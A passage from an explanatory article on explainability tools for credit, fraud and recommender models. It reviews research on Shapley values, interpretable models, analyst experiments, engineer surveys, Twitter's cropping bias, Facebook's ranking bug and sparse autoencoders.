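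The paths had little in common. For boosted trees, two tools' paths shared no inputs for 88 percent of applicants. For 37 percent, the path shared nothing with the reasons the same company had given for the refusal. An accurate list of reasons is therefore a poor guide to what an applicant should do next.

### Models that people can read

Some of these problems disappear if the lender uses an interpretable model. An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

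score = base + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + f₃(credit in use) + …

The income curve shows how much each income contributes to the model's output. The order of adding inputs no longer matters, because each input's contribution does not depend on the others. Explainable boosting machines, the type Amsterdam used for its welfare pilot, build these curves from many small trees that each use a single input.

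Simple curves can't capture effects that depend on a combination of inputs. If an additive model that adds up scores before converting them to probabilities gave the right risks with neither factor, with A alone and with B alone, it would put the risk with both at 0.49 instead of 0.60. Newer versions include terms for selected pairs of inputs, and a reader can inspect each term as a grid.

A readable curve can expose a misleading pattern in the data. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that an additive model assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of dying if they had asthma. Hospitals had been treating patients with asthma more intensively, so more of them survived. Doctors who saw the curve could recognise the error and correct it before anyone used the model to decide which patients to send home.

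Lenders can also constrain a complex model so that the predicted risk moves in only one direction as an input increases. With such a constraint on income, more income can never raise the predicted risk if everything else stays the same. The training algorithm rejects any split that would break this rule. In the income example, this excludes Model 2 but not Model 3, so the applicant knows that a raise won't increase the predicted risk but can't be sure it will lower it. The constraint is a bad idea when the true relationship changes direction. For example, people who never use their credit card and people who always reach its limit might both default more often than those in between.

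Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case for using readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that if an explanation matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original, and if it doesn't, it is wrong for some people, who can't tell. Her argument works best against methods such as LIME, which build a simplified copy of the model. An exact Shapley value is not a copy, but it can still leave out what the applicant needs to know, as the three income models show.

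Rudin also disputes the claim that readable models are less accurate when the inputs are meaningful, as they are in credit. In a 2018 competition run by the credit scoring company FICO, Rudin and colleagues built a readable model from the records of about 10,000 borrowers and found it was as accurate as neural networks.

In the FinRegLab results, the logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820 and the boosted trees 0.871. The complex models also had smaller gaps between racial groups than most of the simple ones. But the logistic regression used only 44 of the 652 inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a readable model.

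Six models built by the participating companies are more informative. One used 20 inputs and a design meant to be easier to interpret, and another restricted the direction in which 187 inputs could move its prediction. The study doesn't report which AUC belongs to which model, but all six were between 0.844 and 0.871, so these two were at most 0.027 below the best. A difference of that size might still matter to a large lender, but the lender should measure it on its own data before deciding that it needs a model nobody can interpret.

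### Why group differences stay hidden

Attributions and readable curves both describe how a model uses its inputs. In lending, race is almost never an input, so explanations of single decisions will not include it. Where a protected trait is an input, as gender was in Rotterdam, an attribution can show its contribution. Disparate impact usually arises from inputs that look neutral, and detecting it requires knowing which group each person belongs to.

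In this made-up example, a fifth of applicants belong to a minority. Their average predicted risk is 0.14, compared with 0.09 for everyone else and 0.10 overall. The table shows the average attribution to each input.

| Input | Minority | Everyone else | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +0.016 | −0.004 | 0 |
| Time at current address | +0.020 | −0.005 | 0 |
| Income | +0.004 | −0.001 | 0 |
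| Total | +0.040 | −0.010 | 0 |

Someone without data on groups sees only the last column, where nothing looks unusual. Adding that data makes the attributions useful, because they divide the gap of 0.05 among the inputs and show that time at the current address accounts for half of it. They still can't show whether the higher predictions are justified, because they contain no information about who repaid.

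Knowing which inputs produce a disparity doesn't necessarily help to close it. Blattner and colleagues dropped the inputs that explanation tools identified as the source of racial disparities, then retrained the models. The disparities barely shrank, while accuracy often fell substantially. Most likely, other inputs carried much of the same information, so the retrained models relied on those instead.

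Searching directly for fairer models worked better. At a cut-off of 20 percent risk, the original boosted-tree models approved about 56 percent of Black and Hispanic applicants and 78 percent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.72. Three automated methods that took this disparity into account during training or model search raised the approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants by 10, 11 and 20 points, and the rate for white applicants by 2, 0 and 8 points. More of the people approved would have defaulted, and AUC fell by roughly 0.025.

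The credit records didn't include race, so the researchers estimated it. When they later gave the companies data on a different mix of applicants without these estimates, two of the automated methods still found models nearly as good by predicting group membership themselves. The search needed estimates of race to start, but rough ones were enough.

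## What explanation tools have done for analysts and engineers

Explanations of single decisions rarely reveal differences between groups, but they might still help the people who work with a model every day. Fraud analysts review payments that the model can't classify with confidence, and engineers work out why a model produces wrong or unexpected results. Researchers have run experiments on whether explanations help analysts, but the evidence for engineers comes mostly from interviews and surveys.

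### Three analysts and 1,300 payments

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with an online retailer's fraud system. A model scores each payment, and analysts decide on those with middling scores. In the experiment, three professional analysts who knew the system judged past payments with middling scores in three stages. In the first stage they saw only the payment details, in the second they also saw the model's score, and in the third they also saw an explanation.

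The explanation listed the six inputs with the largest effect on the score, in red if they raised the risk and green if they lowered it. It came from LIME, a Shapley method for trees, or TreeInterpreter. TreeInterpreter follows a payment's path through each tree and attributes each change in the prediction to the input that caused it.

| What the analysts saw | Payments | Correct decisions | Seconds per payment |
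|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 200 | 62.0% | 60 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 45 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43 |
| Details, score and Shapley values | 300 | 59.7% | 46 |

None of the differences between the score alone and the score with an explanation was statistically significant. The analysts appeared to make worse decisions when they saw the score alone, and adding explanations appeared to offset most of that decline.

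The sample was also unusual because Jesus and colleagues had selected the payments so that half were fraudulent. Random guessing would have been right half the time. Analysts used to a much lower rate of fraud would tend to approve too many payments in such a sample, and with the score alone these three caught only a quarter of the frauds.

Analysts agreed with one another more often when they used LIME. On payments that all of them reviewed, pairs of analysts agreed 85 percent of the time with LIME and 63 percent with the score alone, though there were few such payments. LIME's explanations were also much alike, with the same input appearing for 90 percent of payments. This repetition might push people towards the same answer whether or not it is right.

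### The same analysts, with placebos

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, with the same retailer and the same three analysts but with payments the analysts had not seen. This time 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent, the real rate in the middle band. Each condition had 500 payments, and the analysts could pass a case to a senior colleague, as they could at work.

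The team added two placebo explanations. One named inputs at random, and the other named irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address. If real explanations help because of what they contain, they should help more than the placebos.

The researchers also replaced accuracy as the main measure with the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. When 15 percent of payments are fraudulent, someone who approves everything is right 85 percent of the time, which is more often than the analysts were in any condition. A missed fraud cost three times the value of the payment, because it can attract more fraud and penalties from card companies. Refusing an honest customer cost 0.8 times the value, to cover lost sales now and later. At these costs, refusing a payment is worthwhile if its chance of being fraudulent is above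 0.8/3.8, or 21 percent. Approving everything would lose about 13 percent of revenue if honest and fraudulent payments were equally large on average.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 9.5% | 79 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 |
| Details, score and Shapley values | 9.7% | 67 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 |
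| Details, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 56 |
| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 |

The times include a ten-minute penalty for each case sent to a senior colleague. The score made the analysts much faster and cut these referrals from 5.9 to 2.2 percent of payments. It also raised their accuracy from 77 to 82 percent, the opposite of the first experiment's result.

No explanation significantly changed the revenue lost, and the Shapley values and TreeInterpreter significantly slowed the analysts down. The analysts rated the information as much worse when the explanations were fake, but their decisions were about as good as with real ones. This suggests that they were mostly deciding without the explanations. In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they would stop using explanations that made no sense, while another had read and double-checked them.

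Still, the real explanations made the analysts more confident in their decisions. They said they were sure in 24 percent of cases with the score alone, 27 percent with Shapley values and 36 percent with LIME. But they did not refer fewer cases to senior colleagues.

The three analysts were the retailer's whole team, but three people are too few to represent fraud analysts in general. The conditions came in a fixed order, with Shapley values as the first explanation and the placebos last. By the time the analysts saw the placebos, they had more practice, including at ignoring explanations, so the differences in speed between explanations are less reliable than the lack of any gain in revenue. The analysts also got no feedback on their decisions. They do get feedback at work, and might learn from it over time which explanations to trust.

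### Eight kinds of Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in 2026, with 37 participants and 3,735 case reviews. Feedzai employees took part in all three studies. That is a reason for caution, but Feedzai sells fraud detection and gains little from reporting that explanations didn't help.

The participants judged whether cases were risky, using data on card fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case they saw a model's score, the raw data and usually an explanation. The explanation charted the four largest Shapley values and described each in a short sentence, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The researchers randomly varied which of eight versions of the Shapley value the chart used, and left the explanation out of some cases for comparison. Participants also rated how confident they were and how clear the explanation was.

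None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The study reports effects as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect. Four of the eight estimates were above 1 and four were below. The estimates are not precise enough to rule out a moderate benefit from any one version. The highest estimate was 1.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. If people were right 75 percent of the time without an explanation, that interval corresponds to between 71 and 84 percent with one. But if explanations generally helped much, most of the eight estimates should have been above 1.

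Three versions significantly raised confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. An odds ratio of 1.55 means that someone who felt strongly confident in 40 percent of cases without an explanation would feel that way in about 51 percent with one. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves.

Participants were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was wrong. They may have followed the model too readily, or the same cases may have been hard for both. Either way, the explanations did little to help people catch the model's mistakes, and catching mistakes is the main reason to have a person check the model's output.

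The study also tested the measures that researchers use to compare explanations without human participants. One removes inputs in order of their supposed importance and records how quickly the model becomes uncertain. The version that replaces missing inputs with zeros did best on this measure, but participants found it the most confusing. Another version concentrated its attributions on the fewest inputs, which should make an explanation easier to understand, but participants also found it confusing. None of the standard measures, which serve as proxies for usefulness, predicted greater clarity or confidence.

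Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and only one of the five datasets came from real fraud detection. No customer's payment depended on the answers, and the experiment couldn't show whether people learn to use explanations better over months. It also didn't show that extra confidence does harm, although confidence could do harm if, for example, it made an analyst slower to reconsider when a customer complains.

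These results matter because the Swedish and Danish welfare agencies argue that a human always makes the final decision. Giving that human a list of reasons doesn't necessarily make them better at noticing when the model is wrong.

### Who uses explanations inside companies

Engineers have more use for explanations than analysts because they can change the model. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Feature attribution was the most common method, usually with Shapley values. The main users were engineers checking a model before launch, and few organisations showed explanations to the people affected by the model.

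One company in the study explained credit models for financial institutions. Before launch, risk analysts used Shapley values to check whether the model relied on the same inputs a person would. This check can expose an absurd input, but not one that seems sensible but has a disparate impact. A reviewer might well have accepted the college default rate in Earnest's loan model, since a person had put it there.

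One insurer wanted to show customers how it had priced similar drivers, so it tried to find the past drivers who had most influenced its model's prediction for each customer. The method kept picking out the same few unusual drivers for everyone, so the insurer couldn't use it for that purpose.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on how companies put AI ethics into practice, found that organisations have used explanation tools more since 2023, and that staff increasingly adapt SHAP (the standard software for Shapley values) and LIME to their audience.

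People who use explanation tools don't always know whether the explanations are right. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques among them. More respondents chose a method because it was easy to set up (18) or popular (16) than because research supported it (10). Eight either had not checked whether their explanations matched the model or had assumed that they did.

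Even so, 26 of the 34 respondents said the methods had helped significantly or moderately, mostly with understanding data and finding faults in models. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond, and the fraud experiments show that an explanation can make people feel better informed without improving their decisions. But engineers who suspect a fault can change the model and test it, so their reports of success may be more reliable than those of analysts.

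*Explainability for Embedding AI* (2025) describes a more direct test. Researchers planted faults in AI systems and asked software developers to find them with popular explanation tools. The developers had trouble doing so, although the examples were not especially complex. The researchers suggest that experienced users may already have a fault in mind and use the tool to confirm it. These tools were meant to give a general understanding of a model, so a tool built for debugging might do better.

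### How newsrooms check their recommenders

For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers and product managers at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the Los Angeles Times and Der Spiegel. No interviewee confirmed that their organisation used explanation algorithms, though one thought its engineers probably did. Most debugging was manual. Engineers picked a few users and looked at what the system had recommended to them, or compared a user's history with those of similar readers.

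Three organisations had built dashboards that let editors see what the recommender was doing. One interviewee said that editors reviewing the recommendations had spotted inappropriate pairings, such as an article about arson attacks on a synagogue matched with one about Holocaust Memorial Day. The articles shared a subject, so an accurate attribution would probably have made the match look reasonable, and an editor had to recognise that readers might find it offensive.

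At another organisation, an interviewee used a dashboard to show colleagues that "we are not doing what you asked". The dashboard's report on a live recommender's output was enough to reveal a gap between the system and its operator's own standard. The interview doesn't include the size of the gap.

### The missing case reports

An attribution could show that a ranking, fraud or credit model depends on a leaked label (an input that contains the answer), gives a broken input far too much influence, or relies on an ordinary-looking input that stands in for race or sex. The interviews and surveys described here contain no documented case of an attribution catching any of these faults in a live model of these kinds.

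This is only weak evidence that it never happens. Companies have little reason to publish a fault they fixed before launch, and a wider search of engineering blogs and conference talks might turn up examples. Engineers who say in surveys that they caught faults may well be right, but outsiders can't check their claims without knowing the model, the fault and how someone confirmed it.

The closest example from a live fraud model is Denmark's Really Single. A chart of the model's Shapley values led Amnesty International to suspect bias, but the chart wasn't enough to confirm it.

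Bhatt and colleagues report a clearer example from another field. Engineers at a company that detects drivers' facial expressions used heatmaps to see which parts of an image a model relied on. They found that a model meant to detect raised cheeks relied on the mouth instead, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. The heatmap worked well because a mouth is easy to tell from a cheek. It is much harder to tell by looking whether an address is a proxy for ethnicity. The company also struggled to combine heatmaps from millions of video frames, so the method was better at explaining single mistakes than at counting them.

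*AquaSense-ICS* (2026) describes a leaked label in a research dataset on water quality. The researchers had calculated the labels from some of the model's input columns, so the model could score well by learning the labelling rule. The test scores did not reveal the problem, but Shapley values showed that those columns and their copies accounted for 99.7 percent of the total importance. A lender could make the same mistake by using a formula to label past customers as "high risk" and then training a model on the formula's inputs.

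### Twitter's image cropping

Two failures on large platforms came to light in other ways. The first involved the model Twitter used to crop photos for previews. It worked somewhat like a feed that ranks posts. According to *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, such a model estimates how noteworthy each part of a picture is, and the software tries to keep the highest-scoring parts.

In 2020 users noticed that the crop seemed to favour white faces. In the best-known example, an image contained both Barack Obama and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview showed McConnell. Individual pictures are weak evidence, because lighting or background might explain the crop, and people share the most striking examples.

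Twitter had already tested the model for bias. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, staff showed the model pairs of faces from different demographic groups, 200 times for each pair of groups, and counted how often it selected each group's face. They found no racial or gender bias. But with 200 comparisons, chance alone can easily move the result by up to 7 percentage points either way, so the test could have missed a moderate bias.

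After the complaints, Twitter tested the model again and published the results in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021). The model favoured white people over Black people by 4 percent compared with equal treatment, with a difference of 7 percent among women and 2 percent among men. These gaps are smaller than the viral examples suggested, but the model determined who was shown in a huge number of pictures. Twitter had already said it would rely less on automatic cropping and give users more control.

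The cropping model already provided something like an explanation, since its scores can be drawn as a heatmap over the picture. For one photo, the heatmap could show that McConnell's face had scored higher than Obama's. But someone had to suspect a pattern and compare many pairs of faces to find out whether white faces scored higher in general, which a single heatmap couldn't show.

### Facebook's ranking fault

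In October 2021 Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. Facebook normally demotes posts that its outside fact-checkers have marked as questionable, but the feed was distributing these posts widely. Heath (2022), in *Facebook News Feed bug mistakenly elevates misinformation, Russian state media*, reported from an internal document that views of such posts had risen by as much as 30 percent worldwide.

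The engineers couldn't find the cause at first. The surge died down after a few weeks and then returned several times until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022. Meta blamed a software bug. According to Futurism, the bug dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021.

Accounts differ on how serious the fault was. The internal document called it a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible risks. According to The Jakarta Post (2022), Meta spokesperson Joe Osborne told reporters that it had affected "only a very small number of views" because most posts are never eligible for demotion. Both could be right if the document's figure includes every view the faulty system might have affected and Osborne meant only views of posts it should have demoted.

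A count of views showed that Facebook's system was doing the opposite of what the company intended, but it didn't show why, and the problem took about five months to fix. An attribution might have helped find the cause if the ranking model had been at fault. If the bug was in the code that applies demotions after the model has scored a post, an explanation of the score would have looked normal.

The public learned of the fault only because someone gave the internal document to a journalist. Outsiders had no comparable count of how often Facebook showed posts it had meant to demote.

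### Sparse autoencoders

Newer methods analyse the network's internal representations instead of dividing its output among the inputs. A neural recommender represents each user as a long list of numbers, and no single number has a clear meaning because each helps represent many different tastes. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to express such a list as a combination of a few recognisable concepts.

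It does this by turning the list x into a longer list a, in which nearly all the entries are zero, and then rebuilding the original from it. *From Insight to Intervention* (2026) writes the second step as:

x̂ = W a + b

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, each column of W is the pattern for one concept, and b is a fixed adjustment. Training makes x̂ as close to x as possible while allowing only a few entries of a to be active at once. Researchers don't choose the concepts in advance. After training, they name an entry by looking at the users or items that activate it most strongly.

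Suppose a film service represents a user by two numbers, 5 and 1. The autoencoder has learned the pattern (2, 1) for crime and (1, −1) for comedy, and the constant term b is zero. It can represent the user as two parts crime and one part comedy, because 2 × (2, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (5, 1). A researcher tests the label "crime" by lowering that part from 2 to 0.5, recalculating the user's two numbers and passing them back to the recommender. The recommender scores a film by multiplying each of the film's two numbers by the user's corresponding number and adding the results.

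| | User's numbers | Score of a crime film (1, 1) | Score of a comedy (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (5, 1) | 6 | 4 |
| With less crime | (2, −0.5) | 1.5 | 2.5 |

The comedy now ranks first. If lowering the "crime" entry had pushed down romances instead, the label would have been wrong. The method is more informative than a chart of attributions because the researcher changes something and runs the model again. It resembles a rescoring test, but the researcher changes a concept inside the network rather than a recorded input.

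Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to recommenders since at least 2024, when *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* appeared. *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models* (2025) covers models that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. The autoencoder extracted meaningful concepts, and changing them altered the recommendations in the way their names suggested. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) places an autoencoder inside a recommender that learns from what similar users liked. Raising one entry moves the recommendations towards a chosen theme, while the other entries are meant to preserve the user's other tastes.

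*From Insight to Intervention* addresses a known fault in recommenders. They tend to favour items that are already popular, which makes it harder for lesser-known artists or sellers to find an audience. The researchers look for entries in an autoencoder that are linked to popularity and adjust them, aiming to reduce this tendency without making the recommendations much worse.

Kareem and colleagues cite work at The Telegraph, a British newspaper, that used sparse autoencoders to interpret the numbers representing its articles and help editors make decisions. Several of the people they interviewed had tried to interpret such numbers themselves. One said that sports articles formed a clear group when plotted, but everything else was "all over the place".

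No one appears to have documented using a sparse autoencoder to find a fault in a live recommender yet. Published work mostly shows that researchers can name concepts and use them to steer a model. Sparse autoencoders are a promising way to audit models trained on payment histories, which have no entry for sex or ethnicity that an auditor could change. If an autoencoder found a concept that closely tracked one of these traits, the auditor could set it to the same value for everyone and compare the scores. The auditor would still need to know the sex or ethnicity of some customers to recognise the concept. A negative result would not show that the model ignores the trait, because the autoencoder never reproduces the model's internal values exactly, and the missing part might contain the trait.
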